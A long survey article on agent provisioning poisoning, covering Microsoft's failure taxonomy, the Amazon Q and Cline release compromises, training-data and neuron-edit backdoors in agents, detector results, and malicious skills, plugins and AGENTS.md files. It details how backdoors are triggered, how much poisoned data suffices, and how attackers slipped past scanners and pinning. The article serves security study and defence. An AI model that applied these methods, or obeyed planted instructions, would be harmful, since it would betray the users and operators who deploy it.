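# Agent provisioning poisoning: corrupting how new AI agents are created and deployed

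## Microsoft's definition and its relation to software supply-chain attacks

Agent provisioning poisoning is a security failure in which an attacker alters the process that creates or configures AI agents, so that new agents start with malicious instructions, tools or settings. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, usually a language model connected to tools such as email or a database. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, named the failure in April 2025 in a white paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Agent provisioning poisoning closely resembles the older software supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component, build process or update they trust.

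### What provisioning involves

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building and hosting agents, lists three core parts of an agent: a model that does the reasoning, instructions that set goals and limits, and tools that let the agent fetch data or act on other systems. The standing instructions an agent receives before any user request form its system prompt. The damage an agent could do also depends on its permissions, meaning the accounts, files and services it may use, and on settings such as content filters.

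Most of this is text and configuration. The simplest kind of agent on Foundry has no code. It is defined completely by a choice of model, some instructions and a list of tools, and the platform handles the rest. Microsoft's *Agent runtime components* describes an agent as a stored definition with a name and a version, which the service uses each time the agent responds. Someone who can edit that definition can change what the agent does without writing any software.

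Provisioning is everything that turns a design into a running agent. A developer picks the model, writes the system prompt, attaches tools and grants permissions. On Foundry the developer then tests the agent, inspects its calls to models and tools, measures its quality, publishes it at a stable address and monitors it. An organisation can do all this by hand for one agent but will automate it for hundreds. The automated steps, files and accounts that do the work make up the provisioning pipeline.

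Part of such a pipeline exists in Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and access. Every agent identity (the account an agent uses to sign in) comes from a template called an agent identity blueprint. The blueprint holds credentials and a special permission, and in the organisation's directory it can only create and remove agent identities. Microsoft recommends that each blueprint have an owner, a person or group who can change it. An attacker who took over an owner's account could interfere with many agents at once.

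### The 2025 entry

Bryan and colleagues define provisioning poisoning as manipulation of the method for deploying new agents. An attacker may do this to insert something malicious into otherwise legitimate agents, or to deploy an agent that is malicious from the start. The definition covers agents deployed by users, by other agents, or by any other mechanism.

Microsoft rates the impact as equal to that of agent compromise, its term for taking over an existing agent. A compromised agent can bypass security controls, including other agents that serve as controls. It can intercept data passing between agents and alter or steal it. It can also redirect communication to change the outcome of a process, or do a different job from the one its owner intended. The entry lists six other possible effects, including harm to users, bad decisions and loss of service. The white paper lists the same six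 under every security failure it classes as novel, so they do not distinguish this one from the others.

According to the entry, the systems at risk are multi-agent systems that allow new agents to be provisioned. This seems too narrow, because a company that produces hundreds of separate customer-service agents from one template has the same weakness even if those agents never communicate with each other.

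The white paper illustrates the entry with a scenario in which an attacker gains access to the provisioning pipeline and adds a step that appends text to the system prompt of each new agent. The text plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the agent perform certain actions only when a user's request contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The white paper does not describe how the attacker gained access or what the hidden actions are.

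The scenario is plausible because the model receives the added text in the same system prompt as the developer's instructions, with nothing to mark which lines the developer wrote and which the extra step supplied. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor because testers have no reason to type the trigger. The backdoor is easier to find than one trained into a model's parameters because it is written in plain language in the finished prompt, but a reviewer who reads only the developer's original template will miss it.

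One added step affects every later agent because the pipeline repeats its steps for each agent it creates. Suppose a company has 40 agents when the attacker adds the step, and the company creates 60 more before anyone removes it. The first 40 keep their original prompts, while the next 60 all contain the added text. Removing the step repairs the pipeline but does not change those 60 agents. Comparing one of them with its earlier versions would not reveal the problem, because its first version already contained the text.

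This split between old and new agents holds only where the pipeline copies something into each agent at creation. Agents read some settings from the template itself. In Entra, when an administrator grants a blueprint certain inheritable permissions, every agent identity made from that blueprint in the organisation receives them, including existing ones. Entra blueprints govern sign-in and permissions, not the system prompt, but the same distinction applies to prompts. If agents fetch their instructions from a shared file every time they run, altering the file affects all of them, and restoring it removes the change from all of them.

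### How it differs from neighbouring failures

The white paper lists separately several attacks that can look much the same to a victim. The examples below come from Bryan and colleagues, who use "cross domain prompt injection" for what most researchers call indirect prompt injection.

| Failure | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provisioning poisoning | The process that deploys new agents | An added pipeline step appends text to each new system prompt |
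| Agent compromise | An existing agent's instructions or model | A hostile prompt rewrites an agent's instructions, and it refuses the next user's legitimate request |
| Agent injection | The membership of a multi-agent system | Ten new agents, all with orders to vote the same way, swing a system that decides by consensus |
| Agent impersonation | Which agent the others take for a trusted one | A second agent named "security_agent" receives work meant for the first |
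| Memory poisoning | What an agent has stored for later use | A planted memory makes an agent send extra email to the attacker whenever it uses email |
| Prompt injection | Material that an agent reads | A document contains an order to send files to an outside address, and the agent obeys |

The line between provisioning poisoning and agent injection is the least clear. In another of the white paper's examples of agent injection, the attacker adds a malicious agent to the code that defines a multi-agent system and waits for the system's operators to deploy it. That example also fits the second half of the provisioning entry, which covers deploying a specifically malicious agent. A workable test is whether the next agent created is also malicious after the defenders delete the first. If it is, the attacker poisoned provisioning, and if the problem ends with the deletion, the attacker injected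 an agent.

Prompt injection differs in another way, because it is a means of getting in. An attack that makes an agent leak a file when it reads a hostile web page is only a prompt injection. It becomes provisioning poisoning if the page gets the agent to rewrite a template that later agents start from, because that changes what those agents load. The attacker does not need a password for the pipeline in that case, since the agent already has access.

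Agents that create other agents make this easier. *When Child Inherits* (2026) models an attacker who has no access to any agent's configuration or infrastructure and can only place content where an agent will read it. The injection adds a malicious item to the memory that agent can access, and any agent that inherits this memory may also deviate from its intended behaviour. Under a strict reading of Microsoft's definition, this might not count as provisioning poisoning, because the attacker corrupts an input to the method of creating agents rather than the method itself. The result for the new agent is the same, however, because it starts work with the attacker's text already in its memory. If the malicious item stays with the agent that stored it, "memory poisoning" is the better term.

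### Where it sits in a supply chain

With ordinary software, programmers write the source code, a build process turns it into a finished program, a registry or store distributes the program, and updates later replace it. Attackers can target any of these stages, and each has a counterpart in agent provisioning.

An agent's source consists of its prompt templates, configuration files and any code. Attackers who can change these can affect every agent that a company builds from them. The Amazon Q coding assistant was compromised through a change to source code in July 2025. During the build, the pipeline assembles the system prompt, attaches the tools and grants the permissions. In Microsoft's scenario, the attack happens at this stage, so the template in the source files stays clean but the finished agent does not match it. Tampering with the build of a conventional program has the same effect.

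Registries matter because agents, like programs, use parts that other people made. These include models, plugins (installable bundles that add tools or settings) and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who controls a registry and publishes a malicious model version that satisfies the version rules agents use in their searches. Every agent that queries the registry then loads the compromised model at the same time. Under fleet management and provisioning, the paper also lists corruption of the chain of custody for updates sent over the network. Updates fit Microsoft's entry worst of all the stages, because the entry concerns new agents and a malicious update reaches agents that are already running.

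Other classifications put these attacks under the supply chain without a separate category for provisioning. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes fake installers, malicious updates and poisoned tool ecosystems in its supply-chain category. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines supply-chain compromise as an attack on the artifacts of development and deployment, such as malicious packages that an agent loads automatically. It treats such a compromise as an enabler, a step toward a further goal like stealing data. That describes the Microsoft scenario well, since a backdoor does no harm until someone triggers it.

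Provisioning poisoning happens before an agent runs, while much of the newer research on agents concerns attacks that happen as the agent works. In *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast a static supply chain, in which developers fix a program's components before it runs, with a dynamic one, in which an agent finds documents and tools for itself while it works. They study the dynamic kind and explicitly assume that the attacker does not compromise model weights, system prompts or hosting infrastructure. That assumption excludes an attacker who appends text to system prompts through a pipeline. By their division, Microsoft's scenario is a traditional static attack that is unusual in what the attacker delivers.

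### Whether it is new

Microsoft's white paper classes provisioning poisoning as a "novel" failure, meaning one that is unique to agentic AI and has not been observed in generative AI systems without agents. The label does not imply that the technique is new to computer security. Even the claim that it is unique to agents is open to question, because a plain chatbot also has a system prompt, and a company may well deploy it through an automated pipeline to which an attacker could add the same step. Unlike a plain chatbot, though, an agent can act on the hidden instruction, and the victim deploying the next agent may itself be an agent.

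*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) is generally sceptical of claims to novelty in this field. It compares agents to operating systems and classes several well-known attacks on them as old attacks on mechanisms that agents leave unprotected. It treats memory poisoning as tampering with a data store that has no integrity protection, and tool poisoning, in which a tool's description carries hostile instructions, as a malicious driver. It argues that these attacks need no new theory and that decades of existing defences apply. Provisioning poisoning could easily be added to the list as tampering with a build.

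Microsoft made the opposite case in June 2026, when it announced version 2.0 of its taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* argues that a traditional supply-chain attack delivers malicious code, whereas a compromised agent component can deliver instructions in ordinary language and alter the agent's behaviour "without touching any binary" (compiled program). Jiang and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe the payload as semantic.

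The sceptics are right that the route is familiar. Attackers already break into pipelines and add steps, and a check that compares files with approved copies will detect a changed sentence as readily as changed code. But the payload differs in important ways. A scanner that looks for malicious code won't flag an English sentence about forwarding mail, which might be a legitimate business rule. Language is also less reliable than code. Bryan and colleagues tested a different failure, memory poisoning, by planting an instruction in an email assistant's memory. The attack worked in only four cases out of ten, and the assistant often failed to check its memory before replying. When the researchers changed its system prompt to encourage it to check, the success rate rose above 80%. That harmless addition roughly doubled the success of an attack made through the assistant's memory, which suggests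 how much depends on the text that provisioning supplies.

### The evidence behind the entry, and the 2026 revision

That experiment is the white paper's only case study. It used 30 test emails, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one poisoned message that arrived before the others. It did not test a poisoned pipeline or measure how the resulting agents behaved. The white paper offers a definition and a hypothetical scenario for provisioning poisoning.

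When it released the paper, Microsoft described three sources for the taxonomy as a whole: failures from red-team tests of its own agents, review by groups across the company, and interviews with outside practitioners who build agents. The team also reviewed code and threat models (structured analyses of how an attacker might approach a system), and considered systems that did not yet exist as well as current ones. It is not clear from the entry which of these sources suggested provisioning poisoning, and the entry is best read as an informed prediction.

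Pete Bryan, the lead author, told Lemos (2025), in *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk*, that agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and bypasses of human approval were more immediate challenges than agent provisioning poisoning. He was judging the agents that companies were developing in the spring of 2025, when fewer companies had automated agent creation or installed parts from public marketplaces.

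By June 2026 Microsoft had 12 months of red-team work on deployed agents behind it, and it called the first version "largely forward-looking". Version 2.0 adds seven categories. The first, agentic supply chain compromise, covers plugin registries, MCP servers, prompt templates and tools from third parties. One reason for the revision was the discovery of 336 malicious plugins in the skills marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The new category overlaps with provisioning poisoning, a 2025 entry, but doesn't replace it. A poisoned prompt template from an outside supplier fits both categories if it is built into each new agent. A rogue employee who edits the company's own pipeline is a case of provisioning poisoning only. If a tool supplier changes a description that running agents already use, the attack counts only as supply chain compromise.

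The announcement does not mention provisioning poisoning. Its recap of the novel failures from 2025 lists agent compromise, injection, impersonation and flow manipulation (diverting the sequence of steps in a system). The recap also omits multi-agent jailbreaks, in which exchanges between several agents together produce a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, so provisioning poisoning may have been left out only for brevity. Microsoft reports that the year's tests confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others, but the announcement does not place provisioning poisoning in either group. It is not established whether the entry remains in the version 2.0 white paper. Microsoft's more recent writing favours supply-chain language. Microsoft (2026) discusses poisoned tool descriptions under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", a category in the list of top risks for agents that the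 security organisation OWASP released in December 2025.

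## The Amazon Q release and poisoned training data

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that developers install as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the extension instructing an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped the altered extension in an official release. Three months earlier, Microsoft's white paper had described a poisoned pipeline only as a hypothetical.

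### How the prompt reached users

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where outsiders can propose changes by submitting pull requests that the maintainers accept or reject. AWS also ran automatic builds with CodeBuild, its service for compiling and testing code, which held an access token for the repository. AWS (2025) later explained that an outsider could submit a pull request whose code would run during a build, without a maintainer's approval, and copy the token from the build machine's memory.

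The theft was serious because the token gave the attacker write access to the repository. A read-only token would have been almost useless, since anyone can read a public repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) called the token "inappropriately scoped" and confirmed that the attacker had used it to commit malicious code.

According to *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025), the attacker added the prompt on 13 July. The release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0, which went out on 17 July. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July. The company revoked the token, removed the malicious code, withdrew 1.84.0 and replaced it with version 1.85.0, which Johnivan dates to 24 July. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-8217 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

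Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, analyzed the traces the attacker left on GitHub. According to his analysis, published by The Stack, the attacker put the prompt in one commit and the code that fetched it in another, so the prompt never had to enter the main branch. The attacker also acted on a Sunday, used AWS's own automation account and copied the metadata of a harmless commit, so a maintainer who skimmed the project's history would have noticed little unusual.

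### What happened on users' machines

Johnivan reports estimates that up to a million developers may have been at risk. That figure describes the assistant's whole user base, and fewer people must have installed version 1.84.0. Corey Quinn, an AWS commentator, said that version was the default for roughly two days.

AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had reached users but that a syntax error had stopped it from running. Johnivan reports that the attacker also said the formatting would have kept the prompt from running, and presented it as a warning. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the attacker spoke of exposing Amazon's "security theater" and claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage. It is hard to establish from outside whether the error was deliberate, but either way Amazon's checks let the code through, and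 it failed because of how the attacker had written it.

Quinn doubted Amazon's assurance that no customer resources were affected, because the prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's own machine, where Amazon could not look. This objection is weak if AWS is right about the syntax error, since the same broken code would fail everywhere. But some users said the prompt had triggered on their systems without visible damage, and The Stack reported signs of it executing. These reports leave some doubt about how far the code got, although none describes lost files.

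### Which step failed

The first failure was running strangers' code with access to a credential that could change the repository. AWS now advises customers not to build pull requests from untrusted contributors automatically, and to revoke write permissions that a build does not need. Either measure would have blocked this attacker's route. The second failure was that the release process packaged code no maintainer had approved. Matt Moore of Chainguard, a supply-chain security company, told The Stack that branch protection (rules on who may change important branches, and how) and mandatory commit signatures might have prevented the attack.

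The incident matches the core of Microsoft's definition. The attacker changed the process that delivers the agent, so every new installation of version 1.84.0 included the attacker's prompt. Deleting the extension and reinstalling the same version would have restored the prompt.

The release matches agent provisioning poisoning less closely in other respects. It reached existing users as an update as well as new users through installation, and a coding assistant on one developer's machine does not have to be part of a multi-agent system. The published accounts also do not mention a trigger like the one in Microsoft's scenario, since the prompt was an order to start deleting.

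AWS's explanation also bears on how new such attacks are. The instruction was in plain English, but it needed ordinary code to reach an agent, and that code broke.

### The Cline release

Microsoft's definition also covers an attacker who deploys a malicious agent outright. A February 2026 release of Cline, another coding agent, came close to this. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), someone used a stolen publishing token to put version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The only change from the previous release was an added script that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, on the user's machine. Within about eight hours, Cline had published a clean version and revoked the token.

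Cline stresses that the package delivered no malicious code. The script only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate project, so the agent was unwanted rather than malicious. But the attacker could have used the same access to install something worse. Cline's tool had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Amazon's own pipeline built and released the bad version of Amazon Q, whereas the person who published Cline 2.3.0 bypassed Cline's pipeline and uploaded it directly to the registry. The Cline package therefore lacked the signed record of its origin that legitimate releases carry, and the security company StepSecurity noticed that it was missing.

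Stolen credentials gave attackers access in both cases, and attackers continue to steal credentials from people who build agents. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's build service.

### Training as a provisioning step

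Some organisations also fine-tune the model their agent will use, which means training a general model further on examples of the work it will do. These examples are traces, or records of what an agent saw and what it did next. Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" model perform the tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on its traces. An attacker who corrupts this stage can give an agent a backdoor that doesn't appear in its prompts or settings.

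Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways of doing so:

- **Direct data poisoning:** the attacker supplies some of the traces, in which a harmless-looking trigger comes just before a malicious action.
- **A backdoored base model:** the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **Environment poisoning:** the attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The teacher obeys them, and its traces carry the bad behaviour into the student's training data.

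The researchers used two standard benchmarks. τ-Bench simulates customer service with tools, and WebArena has agents carry out tasks on websites. In both, the malicious action was to send private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to the attacker's server. Most of the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Direct poisoning took very few examples. On τ-Bench's retail tasks, the researchers added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones. Forty had no effect, and 80 made the agent leak data in about 1% of triggered tasks. With 100, or 2.5% of the clean total, the rate rose to 97%. On WebArena, where the training set held 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and with 454 (1%) the attack succeeded 99% of the time. With 200 poisoned traces, the larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, leaked data more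 than 99% of the time, compared with 47% for the smallest model.

The poisoned agents did their normal work as well as agents trained only on clean data, so a developer who checked only task performance would have seen nothing wrong. When the researchers replaced the natural-text trigger with a random-looking string of similar length, the attack's success rate on WebArena at 5% poisoning fell from 98% to 8%.

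Fine-tuning a backdoored model on thousands of clean examples did not remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. These figures may overstate how persistent a lightly planted backdoor would be, because the models started with poison rates of 50% and 25%, many times the rate that had been enough in the direct attack.

Environment poisoning is the most novel of the three, because the attacker never touches the developer's files. The researchers poisoned 5% of the traces on τ-Bench and 2.3% on WebArena, and students trained on them carried out the malicious action in 100% and 92% of tasks respectively. The trigger in this test was the injected instruction itself, so Boisvert and colleagues checked whether prompt injection alone explained the result. The same instruction worked 17% and 41% of the time on students that had not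 had the poisoned training. The training therefore made the agents much more likely to follow one particular injected instruction, whereas direct poisoning taught them to misbehave in response to harmless text.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Many developers follow it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Boisvert and colleagues argue that rewarding task success would not remove a backdoor that doesn't interfere with the task. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

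An attacker can also start earlier, by poisoning the public internet text on which developers first train a model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that documents stating a backdoor's rule in ordinary prose can plant that backdoor in the agents that developers later build from the model.

### How the detectors performed

Boisvert and colleagues also tested existing defences. Guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, screened the training data for poisoned traces. A method called Watch the Weights compared a fine-tuned model with its base model and looked for unusual activity along the directions in which the weights had changed. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 judged agents' actions as they worked. The table gives selected results, listing first the share of malicious cases each detector caught and then the share of harmless cases it wrongly flagged.

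| Detector | What it examined | WebArena: caught / false alarms | τ-Bench: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | Directly poisoned data | 3% / 1% | 4% / 6% |
| AprielGuard | Data from a poisoned environment | 69% / 0% | 10% / 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Directly poisoned data | 7% / 9% | 8% / 52% |
| Watch the Weights | The model's internal activity | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
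| GPT-5 mini | The agent's actions | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89% |
| GPT-5 | The agent's actions | 29% / 0% | 23% / 34% |

Watch the Weights caught every attack, but only because it flagged almost everything. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the test tasks and the data they used to set its baseline for normal activity. As a judge, GPT-5 mini was perfect on WebArena but useless on τ-Bench, where customer-service agents routinely handle addresses and payment details. A tool call that sends personal data is not suspicious in itself there, so the judge has to know whether the customer's request called for it.

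AprielGuard achieved the best data-screening result, at 69%, but would still leave more than 370 poisoned examples in the WebArena training set. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that this is enough to compromise the model. However, they did not train a model on the filtered data, and the threshold of 225 they cite comes from direct poisoning with a different trigger.

Other researchers have had more success. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment called SilentCall, in which an agent began leaking credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and standard alignment tests missed it. Monitoring the agent's tool calls and auditing the model's weights both exposed it.

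### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to remove it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

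Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. The original survived fully in about 15% of cases. In the rest, it was weakened or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then pushed the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. This worked much better than the clean fine-tuning in *Malice in Agentland*, perhaps because ordinary clean data never trains a model to ignore a trigger. But the two studies used different models and benchmarks, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

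Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, the defender's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although the full procedure still removed 19 of 21 in a smaller test. Huang and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on one benchmark. They knew the original triggers, so they could check whether each one still worked. A real defender could not run this check and so would not know whether the removal had worked.

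### Edits to a finished model

An attacker with access to a finished model may not need to train it to corrupt it. In November 2026 Microsoft published research on both poisoned training and direct edits to a model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. They chose neurons that normally have almost no influence on the output and changed them so that, when the trigger appears, each one makes the model output a piece of the attacker's command.

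Editing seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. Rates on two larger models ranged from 51% to 99.5%, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). These rates measure how often a model produced a harmless test command, not complete attacks. One of the larger models also dropped from 46.6% to 42.1% on a test of agent tasks, which a user would hardly notice without a clean copy to compare.

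The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights, which an insider or someone with access to a build pipeline might have. A token like the one stolen from AWS could be enough if it gave access to a company's stored models. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique.

These edits leave detectable traces. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector, which flagged 91.4% of edited models without access to the originals. It also flagged 9.7% of clean models, which is a serious problem when tampering is rare. If 10 models in a public library of 10,000 carried such an edit, the detector would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones.

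Comparing the weights with the originals works better. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, calls this comparison necessary for reliable detection. The attack makes large changes to a few weights, whereas legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly. The backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* came from fine-tuning, so their changes are probably also spread out, and the same comparison could easily miss them.

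Microsoft had announced a different scanner in February 2026, designed to detect backdoors planted through training. According to The Hacker News (2026), it relies partly on the tendency of poisoned models to leak pieces of the data that poisoned them, including the trigger. A model altered by direct edits to its neurons may have no such data to leak.

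## Skills, plugins and settings files that change how agents start

Most people set up an agent by copying a template, installing a skill (a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a task) or starting the agent in a folder that already holds instructions for it. They rely on an earlier decision that the material was safe, such as a marketplace's review or their own first look at a project. An attacker who can change the material after that decision but before the agent loads it doesn't have to get past the review.

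### A shared agent with a hidden proxy

LangSmith is a platform from the company LangChain for building, testing and monitoring applications that use language models. Its public library, Prompt Hub, lets users share prompts and ready-made agents. In June 2025 the security company Noma Security disclosed a Prompt Hub flaw that it named AgentSmith. An attacker could publish an agent whose settings sent its traffic through a proxy, or intermediary server, that the attacker controlled. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 for the flaw.

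Someone who copied such an agent got the attacker's network setting along with the prompt. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* reports that once they ran the agent, all their communications passed through the attacker's server, including uploaded files, voice inputs and their OpenAI API key. The key is probably the worst loss, because an attacker could keep using it after the victim deleted the agent. Alger (2025) reports that Noma also showed how an attacker could use the proxy settings to impersonate the model, which would let them write the agent's answers as well as read its traffic.

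The user granted trust by copying the agent, which already contained the bad setting. The setting took effect at the first run, so nothing in the copy had to change afterwards. The attacker could still change how the server behaved, for example by relaying messages unchanged for a month before altering any.

LangSmith fixed the flaw on 6 November 2024, seven months before the public disclosure. It could have harmed only people who ran a malicious agent. AgentSmith shows that a shared template can carry an attack, but Alger reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

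In May 2026, CraftedSignal (2026) described a related flaw in the LangSmith SDK, the code library that developers use to download prompts. Each prompt arrives with a manifest, a file that can also contain model settings and software objects that the library rebuilds on the developer's machine. Corgea's *LangSmith SDK* explains that earlier versions did not distinguish a stranger's public prompt from one belonging to the developer's own organisation. A developer who expected only text could therefore also receive model settings chosen by an outsider.

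### The AIR skill experiment

AgentSmith depended on a setting that users overlooked. In an experiment that Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security firm AIR published in June 2026, by contrast, even a user who read the component carefully would probably have found nothing wrong. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, retells the experiment from AIR's report and the traces it left on GitHub.

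AIR wrote a skill that interviews a user about their brand and then generates a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. AIR says the preparation took less than an hour. The skill contained no malicious code. Its instructions directed the agent to read an outside documentation page, trust that page over what it already knew, and install software without asking the user. Hoppe notes that an honest author might write the same instructions for any new tool. The only thing wrong was the page's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

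AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the content behind the link.

The marketplace trusted the skill when it accepted it, and each user trusted it again by installing it. AIR made the later change on its own server, and the skill file stayed the same. A second scan of the file would have given the same result as the first, and comparing versions would have shown no difference. AIR didn't need to send out an update either, because the skill's instructions directed agents to the page whenever they prepared to use the tool.

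AIR, which sells security products for agents, says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Hoppe confirmed from the public pull request, review and skill file that the skill passed a review and that its text pointed to an address outside Google's site. The file was still available on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR had explained what it was. GitHub's records can't show how many agents followed the link, and only the server's owner could count them.

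It is also unclear how much control AIR had over those agents. In *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 disclosure, AIR writes that it "seized control of over 26,000 agents". The payload was deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address. Handing over the address on a stranger's instructions is already a problem, but a more damaging request might have triggered refusals or approval prompts. The experiment did not test for that.

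Criminals have used the same delay. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity Labs reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills under look-alike names on skills.sh, a public registry, and added credential-stealing instructions only after the harmless versions had built up downloads. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though this is not a count of unique users. Vercel, which owns the registry, and Microsoft removed the skills, but installed copies stayed on people's machines.

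Surveys of skill marketplaces can miss attacks of this kind. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. He also cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined. The figures differ mostly because Snyk counted exposed secrets as well as malware. Both studies checked skills at a single point in time, so the clones that Zenity found would have looked harmless in either one if examined early enough.

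### Plugin4Shell

The usual defense against content that changes after review is version pinning, which keeps a component at one reviewed version so that it does not pick up later changes automatically. Red Hat (2026) describes plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that update without a pinned version or a check of the contents, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever its repository holds at that moment. The plugin may contain a skill that calls a script, which connects to an MCP server. Red Hat points out that the user consented to the install, not to each of these separately.

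Marketplaces that pin plugins use a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell in four of the most popular coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned snapshot but never verified that the files it received matched it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a normal installation of the reviewed version.

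Here a reviewer approved one snapshot, and the marketplace recorded that approval as a pin. The attacker changed the repository later. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, as Trent notes, so the substitute code could also reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any click or mistake on their part.

The attacker did need control of the repository, either as the plugin's author or by taking it over. AIR reports that such takeovers had already affected 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. These figures are also the firm's own, and they cover skills, not the pinned plugins discussed here.

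A marketplace could not repair the flaw fully, because the agent on the user's machine is what turns the pin into files. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the remedy as a single line of code that compares the installed files with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR had built working demonstrations in May and reported the problem in June. The vendors responded differently:

| Coding agent | Vendor's response |
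|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by 21 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it |

The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR's broader claims deserve more caution. The firm says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, which is an estimate of exposure, not a count of attacks. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because AgentSmith affected a public library of agents more than a year earlier. Still, Plugin4Shell exposed organisations that the earlier cases might have missed, because it worked even against those that had reviewed a plugin and pinned it as advised.

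### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In these cases someone chose to install a component that the attacker supplied, but an agent can also pick up instructions without anyone selecting them. When coding agents start in a folder, they look for an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, and treat its contents as rules for the job. This is useful in a software project because the file can explain how to build and test the code.

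Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a case on a customer's computer. The firm, which sells monitoring for AI agents, blocked a coding agent from installing a package already known to be malicious, before any code ran. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was running. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation near the end as a routine step.

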